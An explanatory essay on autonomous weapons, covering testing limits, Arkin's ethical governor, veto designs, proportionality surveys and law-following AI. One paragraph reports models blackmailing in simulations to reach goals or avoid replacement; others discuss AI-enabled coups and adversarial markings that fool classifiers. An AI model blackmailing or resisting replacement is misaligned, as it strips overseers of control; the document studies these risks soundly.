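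The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" explains why removing individual faults may not be enough to prevent accidents. Perrow concluded that serious accidents are rare but eventually inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways their designers did not foresee, and in which one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal led to the shutdown of the main cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Each fault was easy to prevent on its own. Scharre applies the theory to complex weapons, including the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He argues that human approval works like a circuit breaker because it separates each engagement from the next.

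Careful organizations can greatly reduce such risks. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it began a strict safety program called SUBSAFE. Over the next forty years, it lost no submarines certified under the program. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match this across all their autonomous weapons. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because a long run without accidents can always be explained by saying that not enough time has passed. The theory gives a good reason to prefer simple machines over complicated ones, but a machine with a readable target profile can still be complicated.

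Enemies can deliberately cause faults in weapons, a risk that power plants rarely face. An enemy could imitate the signal that triggers a weapon, for example by putting a radar decoy next to a school. This is one form of what Scharre calls behavioral hacking.

### What testing can establish

An engineer can test a pressure fuze fairly thoroughly. If it does not fire at 9 kg but does at 10, there is little need to test every weight up to a ton, because a heavier load only adds pressure. The engineer still has to repeat the test with old, frozen and muddy fuzes. A library of radar signatures takes more work to test, but its frequencies and pulse patterns still vary along a small number of dimensions. Laboratory tests can show what the weapon responds to, but someone still has to survey the area where it will be used to find out which things there weigh more than 10 kg.

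Nobody can test an image classifier in this way. Even a small grayscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. No rule like "more weight presses harder" lets engineers infer the result for one picture from the result for another, so they can only test a sample.

Scharre describes a 2015 study that shows what a sample can miss. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune studied neural networks that generally recognized objects about as well as people did. The networks also classified some images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Those networks are long obsolete, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often current systems fail. But it shows that the same network can be highly confident in both sensible and absurd answers.

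Sampling can still put an upper limit on the false-match rate. If a system produces no false matches in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. Scharre warns that a policymaker might reasonably consider a one in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces safe, but that a large campaign may involve millions of encounters. At that rate, three million encounters would produce 300 wrongful strikes.

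The figure of 3/n also holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Thirty thousand trials in a desert reveal little about how a weapon will perform in a snowy town. The enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the testers left out, for example by covering vehicles, lighting fires or parking tanks among trucks. This is the most serious weakness of statistical testing for weapons, and running more trials of the same kind does not fix it.

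Learned systems have some advantages in testing. If the software stops learning before deployment, engineers can run exactly the same version through millions of recorded and simulated scenes, which they could not do with a soldier. Scharre argues that complex systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but that operators do not know exactly where those conditions end, so they cannot be sure of staying inside them. He also accepts that a more sophisticated system can handle a wider range of situations before it fails.

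### Weapons that obey whoever holds them

The discussion so far has covered users who try to hit only lawful targets. But someone who wants to kill civilians can also use a weapon that works exactly as designed. Mines and loitering munitions cannot object, and a reliable target profile makes them more useful to such a person.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the greatest danger is the number of weapons that could be used at once. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he warns of swarms that could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. Companies were already flying displays of more than 3,000 small drones under central control. Full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 cm across to carry the computer and its power supply, but he expected specialized chips to allow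 weapons only a few centimeters wide. A million of those would fit in a standard shipping container. He has described the result to Breaking Defense as "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains "scalable" by comparing autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a vast number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole state behind them. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to buy and program them.

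Such an attacker does not need a weapon capable of judgment. The earlier formula counts strikes on civilians as errors, but someone who wants to kill everybody in a street would count them as successes, so a profile that matches any human being is good enough. A small drone might need a trained classifier to find people, but it would not have to tell a fighter from a child. Requiring lawful armies to use more capable systems would not stop this attacker from getting cruder ones.

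Russell's argument applies mainly to weapons that target people. A million radar seekers would find nothing to home in on in a crowd. His forecast also depended on chips and miniature weapons that did not exist in 2022, and on attackers being able to obtain and deliver them in huge numbers. Even so, his argument is a strong reason for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate those weapons are. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) accepts that some military uses of AI, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

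The claim that more selective weapons would save civilian lives assumes that the opportunities for killing stay the same, as the World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) points out. Those opportunities may increase if the weapons are cheap and put none of their users' soldiers at risk.

### Systems that might refuse

Massacres and coups have always needed people to carry them out, and some of those people refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to preserve this safeguard as governments replace officials with AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. They propose that in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. "AI henchmen", by contrast, would break the law whenever doing so was likely to do the people they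 serve more good than harm.

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, but would need far fewer people if loyal machines did their work. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power in this way. Such machines would also have no prison sentence or lawsuit to fear, and that fear is one of the main reasons people obey the law. The same reasoning applies to simple weapons such as mines, which cannot refuse orders, but they replace far less of an army, and the person who has to choose where to place them may refuse.

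O'Keefe and colleagues argue that leading AI systems can already reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, whereas older legal scholarship mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate laws into code before a machine could follow them. They write mainly about constitutional and criminal law and mention military drones only in passing, so their article does not show that a machine can apply the law of war. But it does make a weapon that recognizes a plainly unlawful order seem much less far-fetched than it did when Scharre was writing.

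Scharre's example of valuable human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. That is true of a system with a fixed rule, but a system capable of judgment might also have noticed that five missiles were too few for a first strike. Scharre concedes in a footnote that an AI with general intelligence could consider the wider context, though he thinks it might bring other, more serious dangers.

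Refusal also depends on what the system knows. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist will stop a prisoner's medicine. The pharmacist breaks the law without intending to. A weapon could be misled just as easily by a false report that a bus is carrying soldiers. It would refuse to bomb a market if its operator described the target as a market, but perhaps not if the operator supplied convincing false evidence of an arms depot underneath. An independent view of the scene would help, although the operator may control that too.

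The people who build or own the system may not want it to refuse at all. An army could commission a system that obeys every command, or retrain one that had been refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law. That might work well against a rogue colonel but would be much weaker against a government that controls both the weapons and the inspectors. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal foundations and whether engineers can make legal compliance reliable enough. The proposal is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars but does not attempt to state a consensus.

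A capable system may also pursue a goal that neither its makers nor its users intended, which researchers call misalignment. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude from research on misalignment that AI agents might not follow the law by default. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that in simulated company settings, models from every developer it tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when these were the only way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. The scenarios were artificial and the models are now old. A mine cannot fail in this way, because it has no goals and only responds to its trigger.

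This danger would be smaller if the capable part of a weapon could only break off attacks, a design that fits Sari's account of verification. Suppose a check blocks 90 percent of the crude profile's false matches in the district and, by mistake, 10 percent of its true ones. About 17 true matches and 5 false ones remain, so 78 percent of strikes hit lawful targets, almost the same share as with the capable system acting alone. If the check fails and lets everything through, the weapon makes 49 wrong strikes, compared with 98 for the capable system in unfamiliar conditions. But commanders who trust the check might attack more often, as Article 36 warned about profiles with exceptions, and those 49 wrong strikes could then happen in a place that would otherwise have had none.

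## Prototypes: the ethical governor and simpler built-in restraints

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built prototype software for keeping a weapon's attacks within the law. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it blocks any lethal action that does not satisfy its encoded legal constraints. The US Army Research Office funded the wider project with a three-year grant of $300,000. According to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, that was far less than any of Arkin's earlier grants from the Defense Department.

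### From a proposed attack to a permitted one

Let L be the set of all lethal responses open to a robot and E the subset that the constraints permit. When the control software proposes a response r from L, the governor's output is

g(r) = r if r belongs to E, and g(r) = no attack otherwise.

In the prototype, "no attack" means the robot carries on with its mission. The governor also reports which constraint blocked the attack, so the planning software can look for another course of action and the operator learns of the possible violation.

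Each constraint is a short record containing a logical formula, a plain-language description, the law or order it comes from, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. For example, one prohibition applies if the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Constraints taken from the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. A second memory holds the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to fire, which can change with every mission.

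The program then works through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data, mission information and the proposed action into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
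2. It checks the prohibitions. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target is a soldier who has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.
3. It looks for an obligation. At least one active order must require the attack, so the robot does not carry out an attack that is lawful but that nobody has ordered.
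4. It estimates collateral damage and searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the damage acceptable.

The third step makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets even without an order. But if an order requires an attack and the other checks allow it, the program cannot spare the target out of mercy.

In the fourth step, the program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would work, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It then takes the least harmful position and looks up whether the harm is acceptable:

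| Military necessity of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is too great, the program checks the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not attack. Arkin's team invented the values in this table and the weapons' effects for the demonstration. The team assumed that a 500-pound bomb had a 90 percent chance of stopping a small convoy and could kill noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and could kill them up to 20 feet away.

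The program stops searching at the first weapon that passes, so it can select the bomb even when a missile would endanger fewer people. On the team's figures, four Hellfires would stop the convoy 59 percent of the time if their chances of success are independent. The program never compares them with the bomb, although a commander who has to take feasible precautions would at least need to consider using them.

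### A funeral and a convoy

The team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. Its control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the mission's rules allowed attacks. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace a version of this scenario to a press report from 2006, when the US military, without the software, declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

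The other scenario placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The convoy had a military necessity of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. The program rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, then allowed a 500-pound bomb to be released from a position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

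The simulation supplied the governor with the facts that are hardest to establish, such as that the men in the cemetery were enemy soldiers and that the building beside the convoy was a hospital. Arkin's team openly assumed that perception software would one day provide such facts reliably. The scenarios show that a program can apply a few encoded rules in the right order, but not how often a governed weapon would strike the wrong target or whether it would do better than a soldier or a radar seeker. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin described the prototype as a proof of concept tested in simulation and the research as "baby-steps".

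### People who accept responsibility or overrule the governor

Arkin's group also designed a responsibility advisor, which makes people accept responsibility for a mission before it starts. The program checks that the operator has authorization and recent enough training. The operator chooses a mission that a commander has approved, reads and accepts its obligations one at a time, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since that training, and types a name to accept responsibility.

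During the mission, one person can stop an attack immediately. Two people must act together to force an attack the governor has blocked, and they must first read an explanation of each constraint they would be violating. The system then sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that operators could never use it to break the law.

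They had implemented only part of the advisor when they described it. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. The test could not show whether soldiers would take them seriously or click through without reading them. Experiments on that question were still under way.

### Erring less than people do

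In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin said he was convinced that robots could perform "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he doesn't claim they will ever behave perfectly in war. A few years later, he set the standard as complying with humanitarian law better than people do, without performing the mission any worse, and thought machines would reach it "but not soon and not easily". A weapon could meet this standard and still make unlawful strikes, as long as it made fewer than soldiers would. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) treats this as a consequentialist argument, in which the number of lives lost decides whether using the robots is permissible, and cites Arkin as the main example.

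His reasons concern the weaknesses of soldiers as much as the strengths of machines. He cites surveys in which American troops admitted mistreating civilians. A robot has no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until the target's identity is clearer. It may also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. But some of these advantages come from having nobody on board, so a remotely controlled robot with no software for legal reasoning can also wait.

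Arkin (2015) would use autonomous weapons only for specialized missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarized zone. He would have them work alongside soldiers and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would encounter more civilians. He also supported a moratorium on deployment until researchers had determined whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Even Arkin, the best-known advocate of building legal reasoning into weapons, therefore relies on limits on where and how they are used, much as the ICRC does for simple weapons.

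### Correct rules and wrong labels

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier.

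The crude profile in the earlier district example produced 49 false matches. Suppose perception software makes the same mistakes and labels those 49 civilian objects as enemy vehicles, and that ten of them are beside a hospital. If the robot is ordered to attack enemy vehicles, the governor blocks the ten attacks near the hospital and passes the other 39 to the damage estimate. The estimate will not block those attacks, because it counts the people inside as enemy soldiers. The robot therefore destroys 39 civilian objects even if every rule is correct. The certainty threshold helps only if the software assigns lower certainty to its wrong labels, which it may not do.

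Sharkey also doubted that anyone could write a rule for recognizing a civilian. Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants, which gives a programmer no list of features to look for. A learned classifier does not need such a list, but the people who label its training examples face the same difficulty whenever a person's status depends on something the picture does not show.

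Parts of Sharkey's critique are outdated or were overstated. He thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might come within fifty years, yet armed forces already use image classifiers. He also wrote that Arkin's proposed system had no inference engine, although the 2009 prototype contained a simple logic interpreter. His main point still holds because the interpreter can only draw conclusions from the labels it receives.

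Arkin concedes this, listing better target discrimination and the recognition of soldiers who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. He and Sharkey differ over whether to continue the research or ban the weapons. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also supports a ban, but he bases it on the moral foundations of the rules of war rather than on what machines cannot recognize. He thinks using autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But in his view, objections like Sharkey's do not by themselves rule out constrained roles against particular kinds of targets. Weapons that home in on radars over empty country seem to fit that description better than robots that clear rooms.

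### Putting a number on military advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for this. In his example of a strike near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to make the strike at all.

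The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but its table doesn't solve the hard one. Before the mission, someone assigns the target a military necessity from 1 to 5, and the program looks up how much harm that number allows. Someone also has to decide how many deaths count as "low". In the team's table, level 5 sets no upper limit on civilian harm, a category that doesn't exist in law. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* quotes Peter Asaro's description of proportionality as "abstract, not easily quantified, and highly relative to specific contexts".

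In defense of the table, commanders also have to compare lives with military advantage, and few of them write down how they did it. The table gives investigators a record to examine afterwards. A person still chooses the numbers, which fits Sari's idea that people may do the legal characterization while the machine applies it. But a number can go out of date during a long mission. If the convoy's soldiers have deserted and left the vehicles behind, a necessity of 2 may be too high, and the governor will keep using it until someone changes it.

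### Is a governor ethical reasoning?

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army may badly want to make the strike that an ethical governor is supposed to block, and the army also commissions the governor, writes its rules and can remove it.

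Matthias also objected that morality involves conscience and dissent, and cannot be reduced to correcting deviations from some reference action the way a mechanical governor corrects an engine's speed. This seems a better criticism of the name than of the prototype, which either allows an attack, perhaps with a different weapon or aim point, or stops it.

Arkin also proposed a "guilt" variable, a single number that rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation. Once it passes a threshold, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. The idea has some merit, because disarming a robot after a few bad strikes would limit the damage from a hidden fault, the situation in which Scharre most wants a person to be able to intervene. However, people have to report the violations to the system, and they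 may learn of them too late.

In the German interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias gave an example of why rules of engagement are poor moral guidance. Arkin's book quotes rules from the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, and Matthias reads the second as covering airliners. The governor could resolve this contradiction in favor of the rule protecting civilian objects, because it checks prohibitions first. But this would work only if it received the label "civilian" for the airliner, so Sharkey's objection still applies.

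Matthias also asked who writes the rules and who checks that the code follows them. A small group of officers drafts the rules of engagement, and programmers turn them into software that neither the public nor the enemy can inspect. He wanted independent third parties to build any such module. The responsibility advisor partly addresses this concern by recording who accepted which rule, but the record stays mostly inside the army that wanted the weapon.

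Matthias also put great weight on refusal. Some German soldiers disobeyed criminal orders under the Nazis, and some soldiers refused to fire on crowds during the Arab Spring. He believed robots would never do this. Arkin's governor does refuse actions that its rules prohibit, and proposals for law-following AI would extend that ability. But a government that intends a massacre could delete the rule that would block it.

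### Software that can only veto

A less ambitious design avoids most of these disputes. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, suggest programming ordinary weapons to abort under a few fixed conditions. People would still choose the target, but if the weapon detected something protected that nobody expected in the target area, it would override the order and take a safe action instead. The triggers would include the red cross and other protected symbols, the stored locations of sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender.

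They call this "minimally-just" autonomy and contrast it with the "maximally-just" autonomy of Arkin's governor. The governor has to represent everything that makes an attack permissible, including proportionality, and errors in logic that complicated can kill people. The veto needs only a short list of what makes an attack impermissible. It cannot start an attack, so if it fails, the weapon is no more dangerous than it would be without a veto, provided nobody has come to rely on it.

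The proposal concerns missiles and bombs with advanced seekers, and it could prevent a terrible kind of mistake. A headquarters may approve a strike on a building from an old file, unaware that the building has since become a clinic. A missile that detected the red cross on the roof during its final approach could turn away. This would require a camera, a reliable detector and a harmless place to divert to, but no legal reasoning.

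Software that recognizes only protective emblems would miss most civilians, who don't wear them. If three of the 49 false matches in the district were ambulances and the software recognized all three, 46 would remain. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. Trains have no protective emblem either, so to stop that strike the software would have to recognize trains and, in some wars, tell a passenger train from one full of troops. Each addition would make the minimal design more like the complicated one it was meant to replace.

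Surrender is also difficult to recognize because, as the ICRC's examples show, people giving up don't use a standard gesture in the way that emblems have a standard shape. Galliott and Scholz accept that some of their triggers are harder than others and mention beacons as one possible signal of surrender, but these would help only soldiers who carry one. They describe a concept and report no prototype or test, so there are no measurements of how often their software would abort correctly, miss an emblem or detect one that isn't there.

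### How an enemy could abuse a veto

An enemy could exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition depot. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, which the law forbids, and that it might expose the depot, because surveillance aircraft could look for emblems and planners could check them against the Red Cross's records. Planners who discover a fake can also set the weapon so that the fake doesn't trigger the veto.

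That last safeguard weakens the protection, because someone who wants to bomb a real hospital can list its emblem as expected, and the veto won't stop the bomb. Frequent cheating would also tempt an army to ignore emblems across a whole area, which would endanger the real ambulances there. The veto is therefore much better at preventing a mistake by a law-abiding user than at stopping a user who intends the crime.

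A subtler attack would target the recognition software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers put markings resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed-limit sign. An enemy might mark a red cross in a similar way, so that people could still recognize it but a missile could not. Another group then ran the same signs through a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it recognized all of them as stop signs. Galliott and Scholz think the first experiment succeeded partly because the researchers had cropped the images by hand. The second result shows only that those markings failed against that detector. A determined enemy might still design better ones, and Galliott and Scholz call for more research.

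The two kinds of deception have different consequences. A false emblem that stops a lawful attack wastes the attacker's missile and perhaps a military opportunity. Disguising a real emblem removes the veto's protection, leaving civilians with only whatever protection the original targeting process gave them.

Giving protected sites a signal that machines can verify would make emblems harder to fake. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that works across several frequencies, so that recognition doesn't depend on seeing a painted cross, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. An enemy would then have to steal or capture a genuine transmitter. But a field hospital may lose power or never receive a transmitter, and the law still protects it. Software that treated a missing signal as permission to attack would put such a hospital in new danger.

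The ethicist Wendell Wallach rejects this approach for mines. Writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he says that dirt would probably cover the camera on a buried mine. More importantly, he thinks computerized improvements could make indiscriminate weapons seem acceptable again after most states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. This second objection is weaker for a cruise missile, which armies will use with or without a veto.

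### Rules and judgment as layers of one weapon

Much of Arkin's governor is as readable as a mine's fuze, though people often describe it as the opposite of a simple weapon. Anyone with access can read the rule that the robot must not attack a target near a cultural landmark. The difficult judgments are in the underlying perception software, which determines whether there is a landmark and whether the people beside it are soldiers. One weapon can therefore have a layer of rules and a layer of judgment, and weapons differ in which layer proposes an attack and which can stop it.

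| Design | What leads to an attack | What can stop it automatically | What the software must recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple target profile | A sensor match | The limits of the profile and envelope | One signature |
| Weapon with a minimal veto | A person's order | A protected emblem, site or sign of surrender | A short list of protected things |
| Robot with an ethical governor | A proposal from the control software | A prohibition, the lack of an order to attack, or too much expected harm | Everything its rules mention |

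Engineers could also add a veto to a simple target profile, so that a radar seeker would dive only on a listed signal and turn away from a marked hospital. Arkin (2015) comes close to this when he suggests cruise missiles that use context to decide when not to fire.

An extra layer helps most when it has different information from the layer below. In the prototype built by Arkin's team, the control software and the governor depend on the same perception system, although the team describes the governor as a second opinion. If smoke makes a tractor look like a tank, the control software proposes attacking a tank and the governor checks that proposal against the rules for tanks. The design also draws on outside intelligence, which could catch the mistake, but the team had not yet worked out how to combine it with the robot's own data. A veto with a separate sensor, such as a radio receiver that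 detects an authenticated emblem, would be more likely to catch what the camera missed.

The logic interpreter is easier to replace. Arkin's team expected that others could substitute a more sophisticated reasoning engine, and Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his lab had developed another version of the governor for health care. A language model is an obvious candidate to replace the interpreter, since O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading AI systems can already reason about ordinary legal texts. It might identify a truck beside an ammunition dump as a bakery's, even without a rule about bakeries.

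That change would weaken operators' ability to inspect the rules and take responsibility for them. To preserve that ability, Arkin and colleagues excluded what they called subsymbolic machine learning, which includes neural networks, from the governor's ethical components. They also allowed changes to the rules only between missions. A language model's reasons are much harder to inspect than a list of prohibitions, and its written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. One compromise would keep the fixed prohibitions in force and let the language model add reasons to hold fire but never remove any.

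## Controlled tests of human and machine judgment

Arkin thought an autonomous weapon should comply with humanitarian law better than people do. To apply that standard, testers have to measure how well both people and machines judge attacks. Researchers have tried to measure both, mostly with questionnaires and written scenarios.

### How many civilian deaths experts would accept

Lawyers doubt that AI can assess proportionality, but people may not assess it consistently either. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, asked 1,483 people how many civilian deaths they would accept in two attacks. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

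Each participant read about an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. They were told that the attacker could not gain the same advantage with fewer deaths, so they could concentrate on proportionality. About nine in ten academics and an even larger share of officers considered both places legitimate targets, compared with roughly seven in ten members of the public.

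Participants who accepted a target had four options: allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, write down the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer. Some participants saw a version that mentioned 30 deaths, to test whether an arbitrary figure would shift their answers toward it.

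No experiment can establish the correct number, so the researchers measured reliability. They checked whether participants agreed with one another, whether they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, and whether irrelevant details such as the order of the scenarios swayed them. Academics and officers usually avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths at the headquarters than at the air base. The public split fairly evenly between the two extremes and a number, and its answers did not differ significantly between the targets. The experts seemed to understand the rule, but the numbers they wrote down were far apart:

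| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The middle half of the academics' figures for the headquarters covers a tenfold range. A few enormous answers raised the averages to 2,027 deaths for the academics and 11,448 for the officers.

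Neither academic discipline nor combat experience accounted for the disagreement. Nationality mattered more. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published the experiment in the European Journal of International Law as *Unreliable Protection* and concluded that it casts doubt on how reliably the proportionality rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it.

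The experiment may overstate how much experts would disagree about a real attack. Participants had only a short description from which to imagine how much the headquarters mattered, whereas a military staff has a file on it and can argue about the answer. Participants could also write down any number, which leaves more room for disagreement than approving or rejecting one planned strike. In an earlier experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, found that proportionality judgments responded to the facts that ought to affect them, which suggests that experts do not answer at random.

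Most of the disagreement is over attacks expected to kill between 20 and 600 civilians. Of the academics and officers who gave a number for the headquarters, at least three quarters in each group would allow an attack expected to kill 20, and at least three quarters would refuse one expected to kill 600.

### What soldiers reported about themselves

One of the surveys behind Arkin's argument covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in the Iraq war. The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV conducted it in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Earlier teams had studied the troops' mental health, but this one was the first to ask about battlefield ethics.

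The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that 10 percent of those surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property when it was not necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and fewer than half of either group would report a team member for unethical behavior.

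The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would also allow torture to save the life of a fellow service member. Maine's Sun Journal reported that 36 percent of soldiers and 39 percent of Marines would allow it to get important information from insurgents.

These figures are disturbing, but they are hard to turn into a standard for weapons. The 10 percent may be too low, because troops had good reasons to hide misconduct. But it also includes people who had only damaged property, and "mistreatment" covered hitting or kicking a civilian as well as anything worse. The questions about dignity and torture measured attitudes, and a Marine who gave a callous answer may never have harmed anyone.

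The survey also counted people who admitted to misconduct, not their encounters with civilians or decisions to fire, so it gives no rate of wrongful attacks to compare with a machine's. The kinds of wrongdoing also differ, since a loitering munition cannot kick a detainee but may attack the wrong truck. Arkin can fairly use the survey to argue that anger and loyalty to comrades weaken soldiers' restraint, but it cannot show that a machine would identify targets better than soldiers do.

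### Testing a machine without an answer key

Suppose one machine would accept 60 civilian deaths in the headquarters attack and another would accept 150, two and a half times as many. Both answers fall within the middle half of responses from academics and from officers. Cases like this have no agreed correct answer, so a tester could not mark either machine wrong.

Developers have the same problem when they train a system. Venkatasubramanian doubted that anyone could label attacks precisely as proportionate or disproportionate, and the experiment gives his doubt some support. The table in Arkin's governor has the same weakness, because an Israeli officer and an American one might well enter different numbers.

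Disagreement between people is also a problem for weapons with simple target profiles, because there is no reason to expect people to agree more when they assess an attack hours before it happens. Only using these weapons where there are almost no civilians avoids the problem. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for using simple weapons in empty places, and weakens the claim that a human assessment before launch makes them acceptable in populated ones.

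The philosophical article *In Bello Proportionality* argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Character would be even harder to score in a machine.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, has the more testable idea of judging an army by the procedure it follows before an attack and by how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Testers could likewise check whether a system noticed the hospital, looked for a less harmful weapon and asked for missing information. They could also score its answers in extreme cases where most experts agree, and test whether it gives the same answer when only irrelevant details change. Four recent studies of language models use versions of these methods.

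### Refusing plainly unlawful requests

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, avoided the lack of agreed correct answers by testing models on clearly illegal requests. They wrote 322 requests that would violate the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law. One asked which tactics were "most effective for terrorising the local population into submission". The eight models, from late 2024 and early 2025, refused between 88.8 percent (Mistral Large) and 100 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the requests. Three other AI evaluators voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

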